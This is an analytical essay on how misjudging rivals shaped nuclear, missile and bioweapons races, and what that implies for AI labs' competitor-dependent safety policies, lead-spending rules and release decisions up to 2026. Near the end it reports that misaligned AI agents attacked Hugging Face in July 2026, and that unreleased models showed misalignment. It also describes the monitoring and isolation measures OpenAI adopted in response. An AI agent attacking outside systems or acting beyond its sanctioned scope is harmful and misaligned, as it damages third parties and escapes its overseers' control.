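Soviet leaders also misjudged the American biological weapons programme. President Richard Nixon announced the end of the programme in November 1969, and his government destroyed the weapons. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but provides for no routine inspections. According to Belfield, the Soviet Union believed the United States was ahead in fields such as genetics and assumed it would cheat. Partly for that reason, the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

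Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Soviet biologists said the possibility of the United States catching up encouraged them to favour performance over safety. This differs from Belfield's account, in which the Soviet Union thought it was behind. The two accounts could describe different people or different times. Both are second-hand, and neither quotes the staff involved.

In April 1979, anthrax from a Soviet biological weapons facility caused a deadly outbreak in Sverdlovsk. (Emery-Xu and colleagues wrongly date it to April 1982.) The belief in a secret American programme may have made such an accident more likely by leading the Soviet Union to do more dangerous work. But neither account provides records or testimony linking a particular shortcut to fear of the United States, which a historian would need to show that the belief also reduced precautions in Sverdlovsk.

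The case also shows why telling the truth about one's own programme may not correct a rival's mistake. Nixon's announcement was true, but a government that planned to continue in secret could have made the same one. Soviet officials who were themselves preparing to break the treaty had little reason to believe him. By then, scientists, officers and officials also depended on the Soviet programme for their jobs, and Belfield says they helped shape how the Soviet Union saw the threat.

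### Are rivals usually overestimated?

Of six well-known cases, four were overestimates and two were underestimates.

| Case | Belief about the rival | What was true | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb, 1942 | 6 months to 2 years ahead | Not trying to build one | Over |
| First Soviet atomic bomb | Most likely in mid-1953 | August 1949 | Under |
| Soviet long-range bombers, 1954–57 | Hundreds | 30 of the M-4 type in 1956 | Over |
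| First satellite, 1957 | Slower Soviet progress | Soviet launch came first | Under |
| Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961, forecast in 1960 | 140–200 launchers | 4 | Over |
| American biological weapons after 1972 | Secret programme | No programme | Over |

The first Soviet thermonuclear test, in August 1953, also surprised the United States, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. South Africa built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 while other countries underestimated its progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues credit its secrecy with helping to avoid a race.

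Famous episodes can't show which error is more common, because people remember the mistakes that had dramatic consequences. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had worked at the American research institute RAND, tried a more systematic test. He compared American defence secretaries' forecasts of Soviet missile deployments since the early 1960s with the numbers the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that the forecasts were usually too low. Wohlstetter was arguing against a popular view that American exaggeration drove the arms race, and on this evidence the exaggeration had not continued after the missile gap.

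His comparison is better evidence of how often estimates are wrong than a few anecdotes, but it starts after the largest overestimates and covers only one country's forecasts of one rival's weapons. The forecasts are also not independent tests, because officials who made a wrong assumption one year probably repeated it the next.

The estimates of September 1961 contradict any simple rule. The joint forecast of 75 to 125 ICBM launchers by mid-1963 was right, although the agencies had previously greatly overestimated the number of Soviet ICBMs. In the same period they had, if anything, slightly underestimated the number of Soviet medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not the United States. In August 1960 they expected 250 medium-range launchers by mid-1961, and a year later they estimated that there were 250 to 300. They also concluded that the Soviet Union wanted more of these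 missiles than they had thought.

Officials may also overcorrect for one error and make the opposite one. Houghton provides some support for this, since Germany's failure to build a bomb persuaded some Americans that the Soviet Union would be slow too. The missile gap may similarly have contributed to the low forecasts of the 1960s, but that is only a plausible guess.

### Why the estimates went wrong

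Worst-case planning caused some of the overestimates. Preparing for a stronger rival than one expects makes sense when missing a threat would do much more harm than a false alarm, but it becomes a problem when people treat the precaution as a best guess. In 1960 Army intelligence thought that the Soviet Union had begun that year with only an emergency ability to fire a few ICBMs, probably from research facilities, but considered it prudent "for planning purposes" to assume that the first operational missiles were ready. The CIA director, Allen Dulles, used the same phrase when he told senators that the Soviet Union had "a few, say ten". A senator could easily have remembered the ten missiles as an estimate rather than an assumption.

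Analysts also assumed that a rival would think as they did. Compton expected German physicists to reach the same conclusions as American ones and the German government to act on them. Soviet officials may have judged American promises by their own intentions. Some assumed that a rival would have to repeat their own experience. Groves knew how much industry the American bomb had needed, so he expected the Soviet Union to take decades to build one. These assumptions led analysts to overestimate rivals that had chosen a different goal and underestimate rivals that had found a quicker route.

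Organisational interest affects which errors persist. In one year, the US defence secretary said that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. The next year's forecasts were lower, and senators asked Dulles hostile questions about why the agencies had changed their method. The agencies had started to estimate what the Soviet Union intended to build instead of what it could build. This was an improvement, but critics saw it as a trick to make the threat disappear.

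Selective disclosure misled people on both sides. Khrushchev boasted about his missiles and hid the launch sites, so Americans heard his claims long before they could check them. Emery-Xu and colleagues think he wanted the United States to give up the race, but he encouraged it to build more. The American government classified its low count of Soviet missiles above top secret, which helped keep the myth of a missile gap alive.

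People can also make these mistakes without a financial motive. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND during the missile gap, later described colleagues who believed they were saving the world. He and another young analyst did not join the generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect from it. The RAND analysts trusted the missile estimates partly because they were secret, and few of the people they talked to could have told them the numbers were wrong.

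### Was it reasonable to race?

Belfield uses Szilárd and Ellsberg as warnings to people who work on AI safety. Both men cared about preventing nuclear war but helped to speed up nuclear weapons programmes because they thought a dangerous enemy was ahead. Belfield worries that AI researchers will do the same if they believe a reckless opponent has more than about a 10% chance of building artificial general intelligence first. They might then support a national crash programme costing as much, relative to the economy, as the Manhattan Project. If the opponent was not racing, the programme would mainly bring a dangerous technology forward. Belfield advises researchers to confirm that a rival is racing, distrust demands for secrecy, and remember that governments can't run such a programme without scientists.

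One commenter objected that Belfield was judging with hindsight, since nobody in 1939 or 1942 knew that Germany would not build a bomb, and a Nazi monopoly would have been catastrophic. Belfield largely accepts this. He says the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew, but that better information would have been valuable and that the arms build-ups continued after such information arrived.

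A calculation with invented numbers shows how both positions can be right. Suppose that racing a rival that is not racing does 1 unit of harm, while failing to race one that is does 20 units more harm than racing would. Racing is the better choice if the chance that the rival is racing exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. Szilárd could reasonably have put the chance far above that in 1939. After the Strasbourg discovery it was probably lower than that, so the same reasoning would have favored stopping the project, at least if Germany was the only reason for it.

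The threshold rises if an unnecessary race is more dangerous. If such a race does 10 units of harm instead of 1, racing makes sense only when the chance is above a third. People who expect advanced AI to be very dangerous therefore need stronger evidence about a rival before racing than people who see racing mainly as a waste of money.

Another reader objected that Belfield drew his lessons from two overestimates and mentioned underestimates only briefly. Belfield answered that he meant the essay as a cautionary tale, not a measure of how often each mistake occurs. The essay therefore supports checking whether a race exists, but not assuming that it doesn't.

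### How far the comparison with AI goes

These cases most resemble AI where outsiders must infer a hidden programme from the resources behind it. A missile factory showed how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, much as a data centre shows how large a model a company could train, but neither shows what the owner has decided to do. The Soviet bomb also suggests that when a follower may be able to steal from the leader, the leader should not estimate the follower's progress from the follower's own research alone.

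But AI developers can download or buy access to many of their rivals' models and test them, while Groves had no comparable way to test what Germany had built. Developers in the United States and China also compete openly for customers. Germany was not trying to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union had postponed its ICBM build-up, so the most important question in both cases was whether the rival was racing at all. For commercial AI, the harder questions are how far ahead a rival is and how fast it is moving. Belfield's question of whether the rival is racing at all still applies to a secret government project.

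The missile gap is a particularly poor guide to technical safety. The United States and the Soviet Union already knew how to build ICBMs and were competing over numbers, and the main danger was that someone would use the missiles deliberately. A developer that skips tests on a new AI model may release a system whose dangers it does not understand. The atomic bomb project is a closer comparison because its scientists had to decide how much checking to do before an unprecedented test.

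Satellites eventually settled the missile dispute because launchers were large, fixed and easy to count. Belfield suggests looking for similar signs of a secret AI programme, such as leading researchers who stop publishing, unusual government spending and large concentrations of computing power. These signs could expose a crash programme, but they would reveal much less about how capable its models were or how carefully its staff tested them.

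## Safety policies that depend on rivals' progress

Several AI companies have safety rules that depend on their judgements about competitors. Some of these rules let a developer relax a safeguard or end a delay if it believes a rival is close in capability or careless about safety, so a mistake about the rival can change what the rule requires.

An early example is OpenAI's 2018 Charter, in which the company promised that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI planned to settle the details case by case, but gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Overestimating a rival's progress would have led OpenAI to leave the race too early, while underestimating it would have led OpenAI to keep competing with a project it had promised to help. OpenAI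 also judged whether the other project was careful enough to deserve help, so it could easily have avoided keeping the promise if it was reluctant to do so.

### OpenAI's clause on careless competitors

A later OpenAI clause allows the company to relax its safety requirements in response to a competitor's release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it tests for dangerous capabilities and guards against them. It said in the announcement that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level, presumably compared with the other developer's. Fortune (2025)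 reported that the clause drew criticism.

OpenAI has since published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European legal requirements. In it, the company says it will keep using and developing the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

The clause applies once a rival releases a model, so OpenAI can test the model instead of forecasting its capabilities. OpenAI still has to judge whether the model is dangerous, and a general ranking can mislead it. Kimi K3, for example, was near the top of a general index in July 2026 but far behind the best models in cybersecurity. A developer that relied on the index could have concluded that attackers already had a comparable tool, and weakened its own protections against cyberattacks too early. Underestimating the rival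 does less harm to safety because the developer keeps its safeguards, though they prevent less harm than it thinks and its customers put up with more refusals than necessary.

OpenAI also has to judge the rival's safeguards. Outsiders who miss hidden measures, such as monitoring for suspicious accounts, will think the rival is more careless than it is.

Suppose two developers each have safeguards worth 10 points on some scale and a clause like OpenAI's. Each underrates the other's safeguards by two points and sets its own one point above what it thinks the other has. The first estimates its rival's safeguards at 8 and lowers its own to 9. The rival then estimates the first's at 7 and lowers its own to 8, after which the first drops to 7. Both keep cutting, although they started out equally careful. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but a company that misjudges its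 rival's safeguards might make the same mistake when it assesses the overall risk.

Google DeepMind and Meta tied their 2025 frameworks more loosely to competitors. Google DeepMind recommended some protections for the whole industry and said its own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. By that standard, Meta's model could look less dangerous if a rival had an equally dangerous one, or if Meta mistakenly believed it did.

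### Anthropic's promise to wait while it leads

In the original version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which PC Gamer quotes, Anthropic said it would temporarily pause training if its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. This pledge did not depend on what rivals did, though Anthropic always kept the right to revise the policy if other developers did not make similar commitments. It replaced the pledge in February 2026.

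Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separates what it will do regardless of other companies, such as maintaining its existing protections against misuse for biological weapons, from commitments that depend on competitors. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has three commitments of the second kind.

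| Situation | Evidence needed | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors at that level have strong safety measures | Strong evidence about everyone who has, or will soon have, such a model | To match or exceed their risk reduction, with delays if necessary |
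| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence that the competitor uses it | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Under the first promise, Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence that nobody else is close, but it may stop waiting once it no longer believes its lead is significant. It doesn't say how many months count as significant. Suppose it begins a four-month delay with a six-month lead, and in the second month a rival publishes flattering benchmark scores. If Anthropic concludes from the scores that its lead is gone, it may end the delay, even if later tests show that the rival was still five months behind. Overestimating a rival can therefore prevent a delay or cut it short. Underestimating a rival can trigger a delay or prolong it, and Anthropic could still be waiting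 when a competitor overtakes it.

The second promise depends on how careful competitors are, but an error about their capabilities can also stop it from applying. For example, one rival might be careful and close to a highly capable model, while another is careless and at least a year away from one. If Anthropic judges both correctly, it has to match the careful rival. If it wrongly believes that the careless rival will soon have such a model, it no longer has evidence that all competitors at that level are safe, so the promise doesn't apply.

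Neither promise to delay covers a close competitor with weak safety measures, the situation where the pressure to cut corners is strongest in game models. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the commitments don't cover. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it appropriate, which allows its executives to be careful but doesn't oblige them to be.

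Both promises to delay apply only to highly capable models, which Anthropic defines by their effect on AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress reaches twice the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research. This second test also requires that automation plausibly caused much of the doubling, so that further acceleration seems likely. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled by October 2026 is close to this threshold, but too uncertain to show whether the company has crossed it. Whether the promises apply could therefore depend on how Anthropic measures its own pace.

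### Who decides, and what outsiders learn

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the reports and the development plans that follow from them. If the company decides that risk across the industry is high and justifies going ahead partly by the risks that other developers already pose, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. If that argument is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report.

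The argument, which Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, can be very sensitive to errors about rivals. Suppose a new model would help criminals attack computer networks, and Anthropic expects a rival to release an equally useful one in two months. Anthropic's release then seems to add two months of danger, but it adds eight if the rival actually needs eight months. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the company's contribution to the total seems small, so readers should at least learn about the danger.

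Readers may not be able to check Anthropic's comparison with its competitors. Anthropic can redact trade secrets and material that could endanger the public, but it must disclose that it has done so. If the public version of a report on a highly capable model omits information researchers would need to assess the risk, Anthropic must seek outside review. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see nearly the whole report. But Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days of receiving it, which may be after the company has acted. Reviewers can judge Anthropic's reasoning about a competitor, but they may know no more about that competitor than Anthropic does. Anthropic expects it often won't have enough information to tell whether a commitment that depends on competitors applies.

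Errors about rivals affect security differently. In its industry-wide recommendations, Anthropic says developers of highly capable models should protect them against the strongest plausible attackers who are not part of a credible safety regime. A developer that overestimates a rival state's hackers will spend more on security, and one that underestimates them will spend too little. The same official could overestimate China's models, and rush as a result, while underestimating its spies.

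### How far can democracies slow down?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei applies the logic of Anthropic's first promise to countries. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of powerful ones. Researchers can learn far more from current models, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if they used the time to improve alignment. He also worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly aligned as those that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, but more capable, could take over much of the internet.

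Amodei argues that the American lead limits how much time democracies can gain by slowing down on their own. In a passage that Qian quotes, he writes that if they slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian countries, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead." (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party.) He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible to create "breathing room".

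He puts the lead over Chinese models at no more than six months to a year in most cases, so even using all of it would provide only the low end of the year or two he wants. The rest would have to come from a larger lead or an agreement with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* summarises his proposals for both, which include chip controls, tighter security and a crackdown on distillation, as well as four levels of cooperation with Beijing, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

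Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, argues in GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* that the United States should build a technological lead over China and then use it to prioritise safety. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, also recommends extending the American lead to gain time for managing risks.

The New Indian Express column objects that Amodei wants to slow down and widen the lead at the same time. It applies the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a leader may pause while a follower races to catch up, and concludes that the follower stops when it fears a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. On that view, telling Beijing about dangerous incidents could do more to pace AI development than export controls. The column also doubts that anyone could enforce a limit on how fast AI improves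 itself, because outsiders can't observe the rate.

Amodei specifies how much slowing down would be too much, but not how large a lead must be before slowing down can start. Qian replies that nobody else specifies this either. She infers from American policy that the implicit answer is always "the larger, the better". If officials always want two more months of lead than they have, they will never slow down.

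Qian thinks that fear of China keeps moving the target, because people treat resources as if they were frontier capability. China's electricity, for example, is of little use for AI without enough chips, and industry consumes almost two-thirds of it. People also point to China's talent, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. China's huge stores of data also give it less of an advantage than commentators expect. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so developers in both countries train on much the same internet. Progress also depends increasingly on post-training, the later stages that use specialised tasks and feedback, where raw data is less useful. According to SemiAnalysis figures that Qian cites, post-training's share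 of the computing power at OpenAI and Anthropic was about 5% in early 2024 and should reach 55% by late 2026.

Her evidence is strongest for slowdowns of a few months, and she limits her claim about talent to that period. Over several years, China could build more chip factories or attract more researchers, which would make its electricity more useful. Some of the people she criticises also think that China is better at putting AI to use across its economy, and that a slowdown would therefore cause the United States to lose its lead in the one area where it is ahead. Better measurements of frontier models wouldn't resolve this concern, because they don't dispute who has the best model.

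### A rule for spending the lead

A government or a group of companies could avoid an ever-rising target by deciding in advance how much of its lead to keep. Suppose it keeps three months and slows down by the rest of its estimated lead, and assume for now that the rival keeps its own pace. With an estimated lead of eight months, it would reach the next level of capability five months later than it otherwise would, either by stopping completely for five months or by working at half speed for ten. With an estimated lead of two months, it would not slow down at all. The example is invented, but eight and two months match the two estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag.

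| Estimated lead | True lead | Slowdown the rule allows | Slowdown with a correct estimate | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 | 0 | −3 |

If the estimated lead is two months, the rule allows no slowdown. This loses one month that could have gone to safety work if the true lead is four months, and five months if it is eight. If the estimated lead is eight months, the rule allows a five-month slowdown. If the true lead is only four months, that slowdown exceeds the lead by one month and leaves the rival ahead.

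If a leader with an estimated lead of more than three months slows down until only a three-month reserve should remain, its actual remaining lead is three months minus the amount by which it overestimated its lead. The reserve is therefore an allowance for underestimating the rival. If the errors follow a bell curve with no bias and a standard deviation of three months, a three-month reserve leaves about a 16% chance of losing the lead. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a reserve of 4.9 months, or 1.6 months if better tests cut the standard deviation to one month. At that 5% risk, a leader with an estimated lead of eight months could slow down by more than six months with the better tests, instead of about three.

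A reserve that is large enough for random errors may still be too small if the estimates are biased. A leader could re-estimate its lead every month and stop slowing down when the estimate falls to three months. If its tests always overstate the lead by four months, it will estimate eight months when it has four, and three when it is one month behind. Underestimating the lead wastes time that could be used for safety, and does so without warning. If the public release dates of American models make the American lead look two months shorter than it is, the rule allows two months less for safety than it should.

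The rule also answers Qian's question, because someone has to say how large the reserve is and why. People who disagree about China could then argue about whether an error of three months is plausible, or how bad it would be to fall behind for a month. The rule won't satisfy anyone who thinks even a small chance of losing the lead is unacceptable, since no finite reserve eliminates that chance.

### When the follower depends on the leader

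The assumption that the rival keeps its own pace is probably wrong for Chinese developers. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American developers closely. They can train their models on American models' outputs (distillation), use methods that Americans have already shown to work, buy similar training tasks more cheaply, or steal secrets.

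An AI developer can sometimes speed up its rivals just by showing that an approach works. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but competitors now knew that the approach worked and directed their research towards it. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that when a leader accelerates, its competitors can accelerate too, which suggests that a leader slowing down could also slow its competitors.

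The rule can include this effect. Let *s* be the share of the leader's slowdown that passes on to the follower. A slowdown of *S* months then shrinks a lead of *L* months to:

L − (1 − s)S

The next table applies this formula to the overshoot in the example, where the true lead was four months and the slowdown was five.

| Share of the slowdown passed on (*s*) | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 month |
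| 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 months |
| 0.8 | 3 months |
| 1 | 4 months |

If the follower loses just one month for every five the leader gives up, the leader no longer falls behind. If the follower loses four months for every five, the leader keeps its full three-month reserve, despite overrating its lead by four months.

A government that relied on this effect could slow down for longer. With a lead of eight months and a share of 0.5, it could slow down by ten months and still be three months ahead. But it would have to estimate both the lead and the share. If it is right about the lead but the follower turns out to be independent, it will have underestimated the rival by overestimating its dependence, and will end up two months behind.

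Nobody has measured this share, and it probably changes during a slowdown. Followers may not slow down at first, because they can keep learning for a while from models that are already public. As they get closer to the leader, they also have less left to copy. Arbel and Tokson think o1 made the contest depend less on computing power and more on algorithms, where Chinese developers could do original work. That would make Chinese developers less dependent on the United States than they were before 2024. In some industries, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, leaders have kept their advantage for decades because it depends on factories and practical know-how that are hard to copy.

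The effect of a slowdown on the American lead also depends on what is slowed. ChinaTalk expects limits on American developers' computing power, or on their use of AI to automate research, to erase a chunk of the lead but not all of it. Another option it considers is keeping finished models private for longer while developers test them. American developers would continue to advance internally, while Chinese developers would have only older models to learn from. If Chinese developers gain about six months of progress from following the United States, delaying releases by an extra six months might leave the true gap unchanged or even widen it.

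But the same delay would make the lead look smaller. Suppose American developers are seven months ahead and release each model as soon as it is finished. If they start holding each one for six months, their public lead falls to about one month until Chinese developers slow down, even though the true lead is still seven. A government that applied the three-month rule to release dates would then allow no slowdown. To avoid this error, it would have to estimate the lead from internal models.

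A lead in months also doesn't show whether the leader could recover from a mistake. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that this will speed up research more as AI improves. If the United States fell one month behind and could then move 50% faster than China, it would catch up in two months. Parrack considers objections to this argument, including that China could pool its computing power when American companies can't, and that export controls could fail.

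People also disagree about how much a brief loss of the lead would matter. Arbel and Tokson think AI competition has no finish line, so a temporary lead brings only small rewards. Kumari reports that President Trump says "whoever wins AI wins". If AI can speed up its own development without limit, a developer that falls one month behind might never catch up. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because research usually brings diminishing returns and because hardware and electricity limit progress. They published their article in May 2026, before METR reported on Anthropic's faster progress. METR's report weakens their case somewhat but doesn't show that a leader could stay ahead forever.

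A government can also start a slowdown without estimating its lead over rivals. Fist and colleagues propose setting thresholds in advance for when automated AI research becomes severely risky. If AI crosses one, the government would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Misjudging China's progress couldn't stop the threshold from applying, though fear of China could still lead officials to set it too high. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of a slowdown outweigh the drawbacks, so they recommend only preparations that would be worthwhile even if the danger never arrives.

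## Release and safety decisions since 2022

AI companies have rushed several releases because of a rival. In the cases where journalists have reported what executives believed, the executives usually had the rival's capability about right. Their mistakes were more often about the rival's plans or how much its product would hurt their business. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down for safety, at a time when many people in Washington thought the American lead had never been smaller.

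### ChatGPT and Bard

In mid-November 2022, OpenAI's executives told staff to release a chatbot within about two weeks. The company had been preparing to launch GPT-4, its next large model, in early 2023. Kevin Roose of the New York Times reported in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (2023) that some executives feared a rival would release a chatbot first. They also hoped feedback on an older model would help improve GPT-4. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel later reported in The Atlantic that rumours had spread inside OpenAI about a chatbot at Anthropic.

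The rumours were accurate about Anthropic's capability. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Claude came out on 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4. If OpenAI's executives thought Anthropic was about to release a chatbot in late 2022, they probably misjudged its intentions, though nobody can know what Anthropic would have done if ChatGPT had not appeared.

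The early release of ChatGPT had mixed effects on safety. OpenAI's small trust and safety team struggled to keep track of misuse when millions of people signed up. But OpenAI still spent six months making GPT-4 safer after it finished training the model in August 2022. Releasing the older model first may even have eased the pressure to rush GPT-4.

ChatGPT's effect on Google is clearer. Google had kept a comparable system, LaMDA, from the public, partly to protect its reputation. In January 2023 the New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept and speed up its reviews of new products. In April, Bloomberg reported that Google's head of AI governance had overruled her team's finding, in a risk evaluation, that Google's rival to ChatGPT, Bard, wasn't ready. She replied that she had added to the list of risks and passed it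 to senior leaders, who decided to go ahead with a limited experiment.

Google was right about what ChatGPT could do, but it seems to have overestimated the immediate danger to its search business. Its search revenue grew by about 8% in 2023. Google might have done worse without Bard, so this growth doesn't prove that rushing was a mistake.

Microsoft executives also cared more about being first than about the exact size of any capability gap. The New York Times quoted an internal email in which Sam Schillace, a senior executive, argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term, sometimes with a head start of weeks. A better estimate of the capabilities of Google's models would not have changed his advice.

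### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, Altman called it impressive and promised that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Heads of leading developers rarely say publicly that a rival's model will change their company's timetable.

But it is hard to tell which release dates changed. OpenAI had announced o3-mini, a small reasoning model, in December and planned to release it around the end of January. It launched on schedule on 31 January. On 2 February OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, but it did not publish the system card, its account of the tool's risks and tests, until 25 February. OpenAI said it had tested the tool before launch, so the delay shows late disclosure but not necessarily less testing.

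There is also little sign that OpenAI overestimated R1. R1 scored close to OpenAI's o1 on public mathematics and coding tests. OpenAI had already shown results from a stronger model, o3, and Altman said in the same post that his company would deliver much better models. He may have worried less about DeepSeek's research than about investors, who were reacting partly to a misleading figure for DeepSeek's costs.

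R1 also changed the way American officials talked. President Trump called it a wake-up call, and Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. But the main safety decision came too early for R1 to have caused it. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI oversight soon after returning to office. He did so on 20 January, the day R1 came out, and his party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform.

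R1 had more influence on the debate over chips. Members of Congress cited DeepSeek when they called for tighter export controls, and in April the government restricted sales of the H20 chip to China. Those controls were meant to slow a rival and did not change which safety tests American companies ran.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

The best evidence of a cut in safety work comes from *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, by Cristina Criddle (Financial Times, April 2025). People familiar with OpenAI's process told her that staff and outside groups now had days to test new models, down from months. Some testers had less than a week for o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing.

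The article attributes the change to competition with companies such as Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well. Automation could allow a company to run the same tests in less time, but it helps less when a danger appears only after people have experimented with a model for weeks. METR, which tested o3 before its release, also reported having relatively little time.

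Criddle's sources describe pressure from rivals, but they don't mention a specific estimate of how close those rivals were. OpenAI would have been right to think they were close, because Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and it was at or near the top of several public rankings. The episode therefore suggests that competition reduced testing, but it doesn't suggest that OpenAI tested less because it misjudged its rivals.

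OpenAI may also have wanted revenue regardless of where it stood against its rivals. That month it stopped treating persuasion as one of the main risks in its safety framework. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune he wondered whether the company was "simply focused on chasing revenues".

### The response to Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it overtook OpenAI's best model on many public tests. About two weeks later, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He told them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health assistants. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model.

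Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said that the company had been working on GPT-5.2 for many months and that the code red was not why it came out that week. OpenAI also had financial reasons to favour its main product. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* reports that OpenAI had to convince investors it would earn enough to justify a $500 billion valuation.

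Altman's belief that Google had caught up was accurate, and it changed how he assigned his staff. But the projects he is known to have postponed were commercial, and the employees who wanted more time reportedly wanted it to improve the model, not to run more safety tests. It isn't publicly known whether safety staff were also moved to ChatGPT.

### The slowdowns of 2026

Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reported on 22 July that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks for the first time, after new models from Moonshot AI and Alibaba. (Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which published the article.) Within weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed some of their work, which suggests that believing a rival is close is not enough on its own to make companies cut safety work.

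| Company | What it slowed or held back | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Resumed |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold on 18 August | Resumed 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, announced 31 August | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | From 20 September | Resumed 1 October |
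| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Still held back on 18 November |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Planned for November | Postponed to January |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons for the company's August slowdown: its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and an unreleased model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, whom thezvi quotes, that unreleased models were also showing "various degrees of misalignment".

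After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then checked each type of work before allowing it to resume. It moved safety and alignment work to new, more isolated systems before other work. It also extended its monitoring to all training and evaluations involving tools for models at least as capable as its existing model Sol. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity.

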